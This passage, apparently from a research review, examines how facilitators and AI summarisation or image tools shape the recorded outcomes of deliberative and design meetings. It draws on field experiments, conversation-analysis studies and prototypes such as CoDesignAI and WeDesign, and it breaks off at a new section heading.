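Humphreys later used the São Tomé method in Uganda. *Three Facets of Political Inequality* (Bosancianu, Garcia-Hernandez and Humphreys, 2020) describes 188 meetings in Kampala, where the city authority was planning a charter of the services residents could expect. A lottery decided whether a city official or someone from an outside organisation led each meeting. The outsiders had been trained to guide a discussion without bringing in their own opinions. After each topic, the facilitator reported what the group had decided.

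| Topic | Share of variance explained by the facilitator's identity |
|---|---|
| How the authority should communicate with residents | 35% |
| Whether budgets should favour productive or needy areas | 14% |
| Whether to raise fees and provide more services | 13% |
| How detailed budget reports should be | 9% |
| Who should monitor the charter | None |

These figures are adjusted for chance. Each of the 25 facilitators led only a handful of meetings, so their results would have differed a little even if the facilitators had no effect. In that case, the raw share would have averaged about 13%. After the adjustment, the facilitators' share was zero on monitoring and roughly in line with São Tomé on the other four topics.

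The differences between individual facilitators may partly reflect differences between neighbourhoods. The lottery decided whether an official or an outsider led a meeting, but the officials came from all five divisions of the city and may have mostly led meetings in their own.

The comparison between officials and outsiders does not have this problem, and it shows less of an effect. Who employed the facilitator made no detectable difference on three of the five topics. But the odds that a group would choose to raise fees rather than lower them were about four times as high when an official led the discussion. Officials' groups also leaned more towards social media and away from face-to-face village meetings, although that difference was borderline statistically significant.

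The facilitators also asked whether the city authority was going in the right direction. Eight of the 15 officials heard "yes" from every group they led. Only one of the ten outsiders did, and that person led a single meeting. Officials' groups were about 16 percentage points more likely to approve, again a statistically borderline result. Bosancianu and colleagues point out that the officials need not have manipulated anyone. People may have told them what they seemed to want to hear, and few would criticise the city authority in front of someone who works for it.

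Self-censorship could also explain the result on fees. The two kinds of facilitator held very similar views on the charter, so the officials were probably not just passing on a stronger personal preference for higher fees. But staff at the authority's head office were overwhelmingly in favour of charging more and expanding services. Residents may have guessed what the authority wanted and largely ignored the facilitator's own views.

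The data do not support the idea that poorer and less educated people are easier to lead. When Bosancianu and colleagues divided the meetings by how advantaged the residents were, the facilitators' share was larger in the more advantaged half on four of the five topics. On budget reports, it was 27% in the more advantaged half and 6% in the less advantaged half. These estimates are rough because each half contains only 94 meetings, but they give no reason to think that confident, well-informed residents are safe from steering.

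Speaking more did not clearly help residents get what they wanted. Men spoke for almost two minutes longer than women on average, in meetings where a typical person spoke for five to seven minutes. Yet across all topics together, the decisions were no closer to men's earlier views than to women's. The decisions were also no closer to the views of people who accepted an invitation and came than to the views of people who stayed away. Men's extra speaking time may have made little difference partly because men and women wanted much the same on most topics.

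Bosancianu and colleagues conclude that the decisions were close to what citizens had wanted beforehand, and take this as a sign that facilitators did not push results towards their own preferences. This is in tension with their finding that leaders had a direct and strong impact. On fees, about half of the residents surveyed beforehand wanted no change, as did about 60% of the facilitators, and about 60% of the meetings decided on no change. The decisions were therefore at least as close to the facilitators' views as to the residents'. The facilitators were not necessarily responsible, since group decisions tend to exaggerate whichever view is already ahead, but the match with citizens' views does not rule out their influence.

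An average over many meetings can also hide the influence of individual facilitators. If one facilitator pulls groups towards higher fees and another towards lower ones, the total for the city barely changes, but each neighbourhood's decision still depends partly on who led its meeting. A city that collects advice from 188 meetings might accept that. Spada and Vreeland recommend assigning moderators at random, partly because the moderators' biases may then cancel out. But residents planning one park usually have only one facilitator, with no others to offset that person's influence.

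### Why Tanzania's facilitators made no difference

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, looked for the São Tomé effect in Tanzania and did not find it. In April 2015, 370 people from a national sample travelled to Dar es Salaam for a two-day Deliberative Poll about the country's newly discovered natural gas. A lottery divided them into 25 groups of about 15, each with a facilitator, and a second lottery reshuffled the groups halfway through.

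The event changed opinions. In telephone interviews some weeks later, participants were more in favour of exporting the gas than the control group, and less in favour of handing out the revenue as cash. Both shifts were a little under 0.3 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is a typical distance between a person's opinion and the average. Information alone did little, since people who watched the briefing film but didn't attend the event hardly changed their views on policy.

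But participants did not move towards their facilitators. When a facilitator's initial view was one unit higher on the opinion scale, participants' later opinions were about 0.02 units higher, with a margin of error of about 0.05. That estimate is fairly precise and indistinguishable from zero. Unlike the students in Geneva, participants also did not measurably move towards the initial majority in their group, although the estimates of this effect are much less precise.

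Sandefur and colleagues also tested for self-censorship and false reporting. They asked both independent note-takers and the facilitators where each group stood. Neither set of reports leaned towards the facilitators' own views, and one leaned away from them by a statistically significant amount, though this is described in the paper's text as no relationship. The text and the table's headings also differ on whose reports these were. Facilitators who were anxious to seem fair might have overcorrected, but one odd coefficient is weak evidence for that.

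This test is narrower than the one in São Tomé. Each Tanzanian facilitator led only one session on each topic, so the researchers could not test whether groups with the same facilitator were alike, only whether groups moved towards views that their facilitators had stated in advance. This would miss a facilitator who moved a group in some other direction, perhaps by explaining one option more clearly. In a cruder check that does cover such cases, knowing which group people had been in did not improve predictions of their later opinions by more than would be expected by chance.

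Sandefur and colleagues designed their event to avoid repeating the result of the São Tomé study. They trained and supervised the facilitators, who were to encourage people to speak, stay mostly passive and never give an opinion. Participants received balanced briefing material. The groups did not vote or try to agree, and everyone gave their final answers individually and in confidence.

The confidential answers probably matter most, because they remove two of the four mechanisms. A facilitator cannot misreport what someone tells an interviewer by phone, and people have little reason to censor themselves weeks later when the facilitator is not there. Persuasion and information could still have an effect, but private opinions hardly changed in São Tomé either. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. In São Tomé the leaders' influence appeared in the answers that groups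 recorded, and the Tanzanian groups had no collective answer to record.

Confidentiality cannot be the whole explanation, since the Yale students also voted in secret and their moderators still swayed them. Those moderators gave reasons for choosing one option, which the Tanzanian facilitators were not allowed to do. The facilitators' restraint may also have affected what people said during the sessions. If the note-takers' reports are a fair guide, the discussions did not lean towards the facilitators' opinions even with the facilitators present. It is hard for participants to say what a facilitator wants to hear when the facilitator gives no sign of it, whereas people in Kampala could infer this from an official's job title.

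None of these experiments changed one feature at a time, so this ranking of causes is a judgement. A more direct test would give some groups a passive facilitator and others an active one. Within each set, half the groups would agree on an answer for the facilitator to record, and the other half would vote privately. If the difference between facilitators appeared only in the answers they recorded, organisers would know to concentrate on how answers are recorded.

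People planning a park can copy the passive facilitator and balanced briefing from the Tanzanian design, but not the whole design, because someone has to turn their discussion into a single layout. Organisers could ask each resident privately, straight after the meeting, which plan they prefer, and compare the answers with what the facilitator or AI summariser wrote down. A difference would not prove steering, because people make real compromises in meetings that they would not make alone. But if the record shows broad support for the gardens and most residents privately prefer the sports court, someone should find out why before construction starts.

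## Rewording proposals and writing the minutes

In São Tomé, leaders read each answer back to the group before recording it, but the answers still varied with the leader. Recordings of other meetings help explain how this can happen, because researchers can compare what someone said, how the facilitator reworded it, and what was written down.

### What a restatement keeps, drops and changes

A formulation, like Prévost's restatements in the French meetings, can give either the gist of what someone said or its consequence, which the sociologists John Heritage and Rodney Watson called the upshot in 1979. Suppose a resident says that her children have nowhere to kick a ball. "So there's nowhere for them to play" gives the gist, while "So you want a football pitch" gives an upshot. That upshot may be wrong, since she might be happy if the school opened its yard at weekends.

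Heritage and Watson found that formulations delete, select and transform parts of what a speaker has said. Kurhila and Radice (2023), in *Formulation*, illustrate this with one of the original examples, an interview with a "Slimmer of the Year". The woman talked about a protective shell, about looking "a matronly fifty" at college, and about a weekend alone when she "almost jumped in the river". The interviewer replied that she had really been prepared to commit suicide because she was "a big fatty". The reply deletes most of her story, selects the weekend by the river, and transforms her hints into blunt statements.

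She said yes, but then explained that she saw nothing in life to look forward to, which is not quite the reason the interviewer had supplied. Her "yes" accepted part of the formulation and left the rest unchallenged. Kurhila and Radice note that people often respond to a formulation as if they are expected to agree, so a facilitator who hears "yes" may have learned less than it seems.

In *The Study of Formulations as a Key to an Interactional Semantics*, Deppermann (2011) argues that formulations look like innocent checks of understanding but are powerful rhetorical tools. People often use them to settle what a discussion has established before moving on, so the person formulating can steer the talk without revealing a goal. Every formulation also picks out some properties of a thing at the expense of others. A restatement can therefore be true and still leave out what mattered to the original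 speaker, who then has to object to a true statement.

In *Examining Group Facilitation In Situ*, Franco and Nielsen (2018) take a more favourable view of facilitators. They recorded about 30 hours of workshops for management and development teams in Britain and Denmark, and concluded that facilitators use formulations to draw out contributions without influencing the content. In one workshop, staff at a British university were discussing how to bring in more outside income. The facilitator, Sandro, said there was an issue he wanted "to capture", began to state it, drew out the word "is" and paused. Gerald, a participant, finished the sentence with "We're not here for that", apparently voicing the attitude of some academics.

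The words were Gerald's, which supports Franco and Nielsen's conclusion. But Sandro had decided which issue from the discussion was worth capturing, so a facilitator can still select what gets recorded when participants supply the wording.

### Closing a French park at night

Mondada (2012), in *Espaces en interaction*, follows one argument from the French park project to the board. A resident named Turenne, speaking for her table, had earlier read out a list of wishes, including that the park close at night or else have opening hours adapted to the seasons. When the facilitator called on her again, she started with "fermé la nuit" (closed at night), and the facilitator repeated those words to the whole room before she had finished. The facilitator eventually wrote two entries, neither of which included the seasonal hours.

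When a facilitator repeats a proposal to the room, one person's idea becomes something for everyone to accept or reject. Mondada (2015), in *The facilitator's task of formulating citizens' proposals in political meetings*, calls this the collectivisation of the proposal. In this case, several people in different parts of the room said no. The facilitator pointed to one nearby table, where Rossi and Maurane were sitting, as the source of the disagreement, then asked Cunan, at the back, to explain why the park should close. Mondada observes that this turned the debate into a dispute between two parties, when people could have taken a range of individual positions. For example, a resident who wanted longer hours in summer would have had no obvious side to join.

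Cunan said that if they didn't close the park at night, it would become something other than a park. Maurane gave another local park, the Feyssine, as an example of one that stays open. Rossi then described a route across the site without mentioning the night, and the facilitator began to reword what Rossi had said. The wordings below are translated and slightly shortened.

| Who | Wording | What changed | Response |
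|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi | An axis from the main entrance to the north entrance, over the parade ground, for getting to the tobacco factory | | |
| Facilitator | You want people to be able to link two neighbourhoods | The named places have gone, and the route has become a link between neighbourhoods | Rossi agrees and shortens it to "interquartier" (between neighbourhoods) |
| Facilitator | A place of passage, with a kind of axis crossing it | The neighbourhoods have gone, and the park itself has become a place of passage | Several people say no, and Cunan adds "not open at night" |
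| Facilitator | Taking just the daytime first, being able to go from one neighbourhood to the other across the park | The daytime limit is new, the neighbourhoods are back, and "place of passage" has gone | Several people say yes, one of them adding "in the daytime" |
| Facilitator, on the board | "1 parc traversant" (roughly, a park that people can cross) | The daytime limit and the neighbourhoods have gone | The facilitator returns to the argument about closing |

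The group's objections changed the wording. The facilitator was already backing towards the board when Cunan's table pointed out that the problem was the night, and came back to try another version. That failed too, because the phrase "place of passage" was loaded. Someone on Cunan's side had used it to suggest that the Feyssine barely counted as a park. The next version succeeded because it included the condition the objectors cared about.

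People had agreed that they should be able to cross the park by day, but the facilitator then left out the daytime condition and wrote on the board only that people can cross the park. That entry could easily suit someone who wants the gates open all night, which the participants had disagreed about. The agreement also settled fairly little. One participant, Blafous, remarked that crossing the park by day seemed normal, so the facilitator may have found consensus mainly by narrowing the question to something that hardly anyone disputed.

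The facilitator also had to decide where to write the entry. The board had six columns, for what people did and didn't want in terms of use, atmosphere and identity. The facilitator put the entry under desired uses, just below one about walking and cycling, without announcing or discussing the choice, and no one challenged it.

The facilitator recorded the dispute itself on a separate flip chart, the "ideas box" for proposals without general support. While a resident named Gilbert was still arguing from the city's rules for parks, the facilitator wrote "fermer ou pas?" (close or not?). The final version was "fermer la nuit ou non" (close at night or not). Mondada points out that by writing before the debate had finished, the facilitator helped to end it. The facilitator also changed the adjective "closed" to the verb "close", which Cunan had used and which implies that someone will have to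 lock the gates. Turenne's alternative of seasonal hours does not fit a yes-or-no question.

Anyone who read the board and the flip chart together would know that the group disagreed about the night. That disagreement would be lost if someone later typed up only the board as the list of agreed points. The facilitator's rewording did help the group, which had been stuck on open or closed, find something both sides could accept. A better entry, only a few words longer, would have been "a park that people can cross by day".

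### From one person's idea to the group's position

*Kokouskeskustelusta vastinetekstiksi*, Nissi's Finnish study of how a text was produced in a meeting, found a similar change of ownership. Twenty employees of a city organisation were drafting a reply to a citizens' jury. They suggested what the text should include, and the facilitator then proposed a final entry. Nissi sorted all 44 of the facilitator's proposals into three types.

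In the first type, the facilitator began with "eli" (so) and usually repeated what only part of the group had suggested. By the end of the exchange, everyone treated it as the whole group's view. The second type occurred when members disagreed or the usual routine broke down. The facilitator then followed earlier suggestions less closely, for example by asking a question or offering a "so" that did not directly repeat anyone. In the third type, the facilitator made her own suggestion, typically because the members had noticed a problem with the language that they couldn't solve.

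The first type, which begins with "so", is the easiest to miss because it presents the entry as something the group has already said, even if only a few people said it. When a facilitator offers her own wording with "could we", members can tell whose idea it is. Nissi also found that the proposals mostly made the members responsible for the text and committed them collectively to the work it described. The facilitator, however, had largely put that text into words. This may be reasonable when 20 colleagues need one document, but a member who stayed silent has taken on the same commitments as the person who made the suggestion.

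In Sweden, the pressure to produce something by the end of the meeting clearly affected the wording. For *Closing Moves*, Sjögren (2026) recorded public meetings in a suburb where a municipal district wanted ideas for reducing violence against children. About 50 people attended each meeting, and the civil servants who ran the project also facilitated the small groups. Towards the end of one discussion, a facilitator told her group that time was passing and they needed to find five themes.

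The participants were more interested in continuing their conversation. When one started to talk about language, the facilitator asked whether language was "one of these important things", and the participant confirmed that it was. Another brought up parents' engagement, and the facilitator interrupted to ask whether that was a theme too. A police officer suggested parental education with demands attached, and the facilitator asked whether this was a third theme, "parental education voluntarily or a must?" People hummed yes and went on talking.

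"Yes" does not answer that question. Compulsory classes for parents are a very different policy from voluntary ones, and the facilitator could have written down either, or just "parental education", with equal support. Sjögren found that participants rarely questioned the facilitators' interpretations. The group may have been content with them, or it may have been paying more attention to the conversation than to the list.

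Another facilitator in the same project asked participants to do the writing. She suggested that the words "mixed backgrounds" could go in a box on the form, below the heading of a parents' group. The man with the pen asked "here?" twice, then spelled the words out as he wrote. The idea had come up earlier in the group's discussion, but anyone who later saw the handwriting would reasonably assume that a resident had chosen the words.

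### Two children in a Belgian policy lab

Participants with less status than the facilitator may find it harder to keep their meaning intact. *The Challenge of Facilitating Migrant Children's Proposals in Deliberative Meetings* (Baraldi, 2026) analyses about 400 minutes of video from two meetings in a Belgian city. The city wanted proposals for helping children with a migration background feel at home in its schools. Two such children, both at primary school, took part, and one facilitator's job was to support them.

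A girl proposed that when Muslim pupils stay at home for the Sugar Feast, the festival at the end of Ramadan, the other pupils should not have lessons either. The facilitator responded by suggesting "indeed cooking something" or learning about the feast, and later suggested that the class cook together. The girl explained that the other pupils find the present arrangement unfair because Muslim pupils also stay at home at Christmas, while the others have to go to school during the Sugar Feast. Baraldi takes her to be proposing a day at home for everyone, which a cooking session would not provide. But the girl may have meant only a school day without lessons, in which case the facilitator's version was closer to what she proposed.

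In another exchange, the children were thinking about a flag to represent their values, and one suggested a girl with a headscarf. The facilitator said yes, "or a boy with a skirt". Baraldi reads this as turning a cultural symbol into a neutral one, but the facilitator appears to have added an option without rejecting the first.

The clearest change to a proposal came when the group reported back. One child proposed "respect", and the facilitator explained it as "respect for each other, so mutual respect". The session's chair then asked the child what she meant, and she said that people without a migration background should respect people who have one. The facilitator had turned a request to the majority into a duty for everyone.

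Baraldi describes most of the facilitator's restatements as upshots, which added meaning, and relatively few as keeping to the gist. The two children often resisted by repeating an idea or giving another example. Their school did not let them attend the third and last meeting, so they had no part in the final recommendations. The study covers only these two children and one facilitator, and it cannot show that adults with the same proposals would have had an easier time. Baraldi blames the wider position of migrant children in society more than the facilitator.

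### Minutes written after the meeting

Whoever writes the minutes afterwards has to reword the discussion again, this time without an audience. Suppose a city officer had to combine the French board and flip chart into one sentence. "Residents want a park that people can cross, and asked whether it should close at night" would match both. "Residents agreed on a daytime route and were divided about the night" would match the discussion better, but only someone who remembered the discussion could write it.

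*Meeting minutes as symbolic action* (McEachern, 1998), an ethnography based on close observation of a theatre organisation, describes a deliberate use of this power. An administrator used the minutes of a board meeting to influence the directors to vote to disband the organisation. McEachern connects the case to a theory that administrators get more of their power from manipulating symbols, including an organisation's language, than from controlling its resources.

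The administrator's minutes were for the directors whose own meeting they described, so minutes can influence people who have another source as well as outsiders who don't. Directors have their own memories of a meeting, but they may trust a written account over a vague recollection, and they often have the minutes in front of them when they next discuss the subject. One theatre is not enough to show how common this is, or whether the directors would have voted differently after reading other minutes. Most minute-takers also have much less at stake than an administrator who wants a particular vote, so they are more likely to influence a board through a small omission, like the missing words "by day", than through a sustained effort to sway it.

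### What the evidence cannot measure

These studies are all qualitative, so they show how rewording can influence a group's record, but not how large the influence is or how often it changes a decision. Conversation analysts choose extracts that show a practice clearly, so their articles are not evidence of how common striking examples are in ordinary meetings. Nissi's 44 proposals all come from one meeting with one facilitator. None of these researchers assigned a different facilitator to similar groups for comparison. The São Tomé study did compare leaders, but its figures combine rewording with everything else a leader does.

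The recordings provide detail that the experiments lack. A statistical comparison could show that one facilitator's groups favoured a through route more often than another's, but not why. In Mondada's transcript, two or three words are lost between the spoken agreement and the board, which is a plausible cause. To measure how much such losses matter, researchers could give several minute-takers the same recording and ask the original speakers which entries they accept as their own, without telling them who wrote which.

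### Objecting, approving and dividing the work

Participants can correct the record most easily while someone is writing it in front of them. *Embodied trajectories of writing of collective proposals in grassroots democracy meetings* describes the writing on the French boards as public and open to revision. In the dispute about the night, residents forced two changes of wording before anything went on the board. The text on a board is also short enough for everyone to check.

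But offering to write something down can also be a way of ending a discussion. In another of the French meetings, a resident named Michaud said that converting barracks into student housing was fashionable, and that the group should say it did not want housing. In the transcript in the study by Mondada and colleagues, the facilitator, Pernetti, offered three times to note this down, while explaining that buildings would come up at a later stage. Michaud twice replied "I insist". He wanted the group to discuss the idea now, not just record it on the board.

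Few people are as persistent as Michaud, since correcting a facilitator means interrupting the meeting, often over what looks like a detail. Sjögren also notes that facilitators tend to know more about the subject and the procedure. The wording of the question probably matters too. "What have I left out?" is harder to answer with a hum than "Is that right?", and it asks about deletions, the changes people are least likely to notice. The Belgian example suggests asking the person who made the proposal before asking the whole room, since a group can approve a version that the proposer would reject.

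Approving the minutes later gives people time to read carefully, without a facilitator waiting for an answer. This suits a board better than a public meeting, since residents who came for one evening may never see the draft. People approving minutes also tend to check whether they are accurate. "A park that people can cross" is accurate, so a resident skimming the draft two weeks later could easily approve it without noticing that the daytime limit was missing. Printing the speakers' own words next to the short entries would make omissions easier to spot.

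A third safeguard is to have one person facilitate and another keep the record. The facilitator can then listen without having to write, and the second person can notice when a summary differs from what someone said. One of Franco and Nielsen's extracts shows both the benefit and the weakness of this. Near the end of the university workshop, the second facilitator, Alfie, asked a participant named Jean, "So you're saying you'll do it?" She answered that it was what she had put down. Alfie asked again, she confirmed, and he announced "We have an action" while pointing at her and looking at Sandro, who was running the software that displayed the group's work. Franco and Nielsen interpret the look as a signal to record the action.

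Sandro repeated the announcement as a question, which gave Jean another chance to speak. She described it as something she "would hope to do" and said she was a bit scared. A single facilitator who was also keeping the record might have moved on before she said so. But Sandro was responding to a signal from a colleague who had already turned a tentative plan into an "action". Dividing the work helps most if the recorder listens to the participants directly and is free to question the facilitator's summary. It also requires a second person at every table. A council that cannot afford one might use an AI summariser as the recorder, although the model would also do some rewording.

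## How AI systems extract a shared intention from a design discussion

In a design project, someone has to work out what the group wants, as well as record what it discussed, because the next step is to draw or build it. CoDesignAI, a prototype web tool for redesigning streets, gives this job to a language model. Residents type ideas into a shared chat, and the model turns the chat into a short list of "key design intentions". An image model then edits a Google Street View picture of the street to match the list.

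*CoDesignAI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the tool with a chat between two residents. One wants on-street containers for the rubbish piled on the pavement, and the other wants wooden benches and planters. A list could include both requests without describing a plan the residents share, because someone who asks for containers may not want benches.

Getting from talk to a design takes six steps, and at each one a person or a program has to make a choice.

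| Step | What someone or something has to choose |
|---|---|
| Turn speech into text | Which words to keep when people overlap, mumble or switch languages |
| Select remarks | What counts as a design idea, and what is only a question, a worry or a joke |
| Merge similar remarks | How alike two remarks must be to become one entry, and what to call it |
| State what the group wants | How much agreement is enough, and what to do about conflict |
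| Turn the statement into a brief, image or plan | How to fill in details that nobody mentioned |
| Show it to the group | Which version people see, and who can change it before the next round |

### What makes an intention shared

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for people to intend something together. Michael Bratman, in *Shared Intention* (1993), builds the idea out of individual intentions. On this account, Ana and Ben share an intention to plant a garden when:

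- each of them intends that they plant it together;
- each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, through detailed plans that fit together;
- all of this is common knowledge, so each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Their detailed plans don't have to match from the start. Ana may want vegetables and Ben roses, as long as both are willing to work out a garden that suits them both. If Ana would accept only vegetables on the whole plot and Ben only roses, they have no shared intention, even though both would say "we want a garden".

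Margaret Gilbert's rival account in *Walking Together* (1990) starts from the group. People share an intention when they are jointly committed to it, which happens when each openly shows that they are ready to be committed with the others. After that, nobody can end the commitment alone, and the others have a right to complain if someone breaks it. Someone who argued for a sports court and then openly accepted the garden is committed with the others, whatever they privately intend. Bratman would also require this person to intend the garden, even if reluctantly.

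On either account, similar remarks do not establish a shared intention. If five residents separately fill in comment cards asking for more seating, they have similar wishes but have not accepted anything together. Better evidence would be an exchange in which someone makes a proposal and the others accept it in front of everyone, as the French residents did when they said yes to a daytime route across the park.

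"Extracting" a shared intention is often the wrong description, because if the group hasn't formed one yet, a model can only suggest what it might be. If the group accepts the suggestion, it becomes their shared intention, so how a system asks for acceptance matters as much as the accuracy of its summary.

### From talk to a list of remarks

The first step, transcribing the discussion, can make it unclear whose idea is whose. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (Beck, Cucinella and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in Madrid in 2024. Five stroke survivors each joined a group of clinicians, researchers and people from industry to design something for a task the survivor found difficult, such as getting pills out of a blister pack. Each group recorded its problem and solution on a worksheet, with a sketch. For the researchers' later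 analysis, software transcribed and translated the recordings, and a language model extracted information from the transcripts. The facilitators had also translated between Spanish and English during the discussion, so a patient's idea could appear in the transcript twice, once in the patient's words and once in the facilitator's. A model might mistake this for two people agreeing.

*PointAloud* (2026) shows how software can select and merge remarks, though for a single designer thinking aloud over a floor plan. The system cuts the designer's speech into snippets, summarises each in a short note, gives each note a category label and groups the notes by theme. One note, "Ensure main door is accessible and stroller-friendly", is labelled "Design Intent". The designer later filters the notes by label to prepare for a client meeting, so a mislabelled remark could easily be missing from the meeting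 document.

A designer working alone can correct the label an AI system gives her remark, because she knows what she meant. In a group discussion, "could there be a ramp?" might be a request for information or a polite demand. If the system labels it as a question, it may never reach the list of what people want, and the person who asked may not know that the system labels remarks at all.

Some systems also add things that people did not say. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) presents a method for software interviews that keeps these additions separate. A model first extracts only the requirements the interviewee stated, with a link to the source in the transcript. It then infers further requirements that seem plausible. The evaluation measures the accuracy of the stated requirements, while experts judge whether the inferred ones are actionable,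 clear and practical. A requirement can be all three without anyone wanting it, so a design group would need to see which entries the model had inferred.

### The instructions behind the list

CoDesignAI does not make this separation. Zhang and colleagues publish their instructions to the model, which show how much of the result someone can decide before any resident writes anything.

The model must produce four to six entries of 6 to 14 words each, so a group that has agreed on only one thing will still get at least four. The facilitator in Sjögren's recordings similarly needed five themes before time ran out. Each entry must describe something concrete to implement, "not policy/cost/governance". Whether to close the French park at night is a policy question, so a model that followed this instruction would leave out the residents' main dispute. If participants hint at "more green" in the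 chat, the model should favour greenery and other changes to the street or site.

The entries must not include usernames or closely paraphrase the chat. Someone who reads only the list can't tell whether an entry came from one resident or all of them, but users can download the full chat and check.

A separate AI facilitator replies in the chat after each round, with instructions to find common ground or propose a compromise when ideas conflict. This may help the residents, but if the compromise goes straight onto the list of key intentions, the list won't show that they disagreed. The model that writes the list also draws on the facilitator's messages, which are supposed to include occasional questions such as "What if we include more public seating?" Seating might then appear among the group's key intentions even if nobody replied.

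Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the tool with real groups, so these risks are inferred from its instructions. Residents can guard against them by editing, removing or adding entries before the system makes an image. However, although the facilitator waits for every resident to post a message before it replies, any one resident can generate the image. Zhang and colleagues expect groups to repeat the process until everyone agrees on the picture, but they describe no step where each person must confirm their agreement.

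### When the agreed points contradict the decision

Asking everyone to approve each entry would help, but a majority can accept every entry and still reject the plan the entries imply. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloé are deciding whether to build a sports court. They all think it should be built if there is both demand and money for it, and not otherwise.

| | There is demand | There is money | Build it |
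|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloé | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident's views are consistent, but two of the three think there is demand, two think there is money, and two oppose building. The two opponents reject the project for different reasons, and a majority disagrees with each reason. This is the discursive dilemma, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). It differs from the voting cycles because the residents are not ranking options.

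Suppose most residents agree that there is demand for a sports court and that there is money for it, but the group does not decide in favour of building one. An AI summariser that lists the two points of agreement would report each majority view accurately, but a council officer who read the list would probably conclude that the residents wanted the court.

If three people each took one of the four consistent positions at random, this would happen about 9% of the time (6 of 64 combinations). In very large groups, the figure would approach 25%. Real residents don't form opinions at random, so these figures show only that the pattern can occur without an unusual group of people.

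A better prompt can't remove the problem completely. List and Pettit proved that no method can do all of the following: accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, count everyone equally, treat every statement in the same way, and always give a complete and consistent result. A group has to give up at least one of these. It could let the reasons settle the decision and build the court, or let the vote on building settle it and not build. A summariser that reports only the reasons in effect chooses the first option for the group.

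CoDesignAI's instructions could make this problem worse because they exclude cost. The system would probably leave out the residents' disagreement about money and record an entry such as "Install a sports court beside the playground", which two of the three oppose. The simplest remedy is to ask residents directly for their overall decision and record it next to their reasons, with the number who support each.

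### When people write the prompts

In many workshops that use AI, a person works out what the group wants and the model only generates the images. Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*, studied two sessions at a Japanese science museum in September 2025. Thirty-one participants in eight groups imagined future cities that used digital signs. Facilitators from the research team listened, wrote the image prompts themselves, and could generate several pictures before choosing one to show. The group discussed the picture, the facilitator wrote another prompt, and the cycle ran two to four times.

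WeDesign, a platform for planning public spaces in Montréal, gave residents more control over the prompts. Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) describe a workshop where 14 residents worked in five groups, each with an architect or planner and an AI specialist. The residents supplied most of the ideas as keywords, and the specialist advised on how to phrase them. The groups wrote about 440 prompts and got four images for each.

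| Case | Who stated what the group wanted | Who chose the image |
|---|---|---|
| CoDesignAI | A language model, with residents able to edit the list | Any resident could generate one |
| Kubota and colleagues | The facilitator | The facilitator |
| WeDesign | Residents, with advice on wording | Residents, by talking it over |
| Beck and colleagues | The group, on a worksheet (a language model later analysed the transcripts for research) | No AI image, since the group drew its own sketch |

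The two image workshops therefore show only what can happen once someone has written down what a group wants, not whether a language model understands it. In Montréal, early prompts with many requirements produced cluttered or surreal pictures, so groups experimented with the order of keywords. French speakers often wrote in English because the image model handled it better, and sometimes replaced local references with simpler English words. When one group asked for wheelchair-friendly benches, the model scattered wheelchairs around the scene but did not show a place where someone in a wheelchair could sit with friends.

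Participants in WeDesign also asked for a way to vote on the images as a group, because they had been relying on informal spoken agreement. Voting would show which image most people preferred, but that image might still contain a feature that most of them disliked.

Members of one of the Japanese groups suggested putting displays on bridges, road surfaces and guardrails. The facilitator's prompts combined these ideas, and the picture of the resulting city put the group off. One participant said that "everything feels too artificial", and another would not want to go there. The picture helped people see the whole and they changed their minds, so this isn't a discursive dilemma. But a list of the individual proposals would have recorded a plan that the group went on to reject.

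### How the picture changes the next round

In another Japanese group, several people independently suggested using signs in disasters, for example to show evacuation routes or information about missing people. The facilitator put these ideas in the prompt. But the picture mostly showed one participant's idea, roads with built-in signs, and the disaster uses were barely visible. The group then talked mainly about lanes, traffic and separating pedestrians from vehicles. In the final presentation, only the moderator mentioned disasters.

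The disaster ideas were lost even though nobody had rejected them and they were in the prompt, so reading the text that goes into an image model is not enough to catch this kind of loss. The person who had suggested the road signs became central to the discussion. Another participant asked whether the park they had discussed was "somewhere else" and did not speak again in the recording. Others adapted better. One person who had proposed a disaster use joined the new discussion with an idea about automated driving, and the group's interest in giving people information suited to the situation continued in the form of real-time traffic guidance.

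Ideas can also disappear later in the process. One group wanted roads for many kinds of vehicles moving at different speeds, and an early picture showed them. A later version had mostly ordinary cars, and the group did not mention the variety of vehicles when it presented its work.

Image models also add details that nobody requested. The same group received a picture with semi-transparent displays, and one participant pointed out that these could provide information without spoiling the view. In Montréal, a picture included a wooden bench though nobody had asked for wood, and participants then wrote "wooden bench" into later prompts.

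An idea that began with a model can still become a group's shared intention, because neither Bratman nor Gilbert requires the group to have thought of it first. If everyone in Montréal knowingly agreed on the wooden bench, it was their shared intention. But a planner should not use the final prompts as evidence of what residents wanted when they arrived. Keeping the prompts and images from every round would show when the bench first appeared.

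The Japanese participants liked the process and rated the final pictures closer to the future they had imagined than the pictures shown at the start, with averages of 1.87 and 1.00 on a scale from −3 to +3. The higher rating could mean that the pictures came to match people's ideas better, or that seeing the pictures changed those ideas. The questionnaire came at the end, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The first pictures were also easy to improve on, because the facilitators had made them in advance without any input from the group.

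The study had no comparison group without AI images. People tend to drop topics in any 30-minute discussion, and the facilitators' prompts and questions also affected what came next. The recordings are good evidence that the pictures influenced the discussion, particularly where an idea was in the prompt and missing from the image, but they can't show how much. Kubota and colleagues suggest pausing briefly between pictures so the group can ask what is missing.

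Words and working prototypes can feed back into a discussion in the same way. *Leveraging LLMs for Design Ideation* (2025) describes a tool that displays ten keywords related to a group's discussion. The group settles on one and carries on, so the tool's choice of words sets an agenda for what the group discusses next. In software companies, some product owners (the people responsible for what a product should do) now generate clickable screens during meetings with customers. *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026) reports that this gives people something concrete to discuss, and that changes to the prototype go straight into the requirements. A customer who asks for a larger button may also be accepting a layout that the model happened to choose.

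### Asking the model to decide

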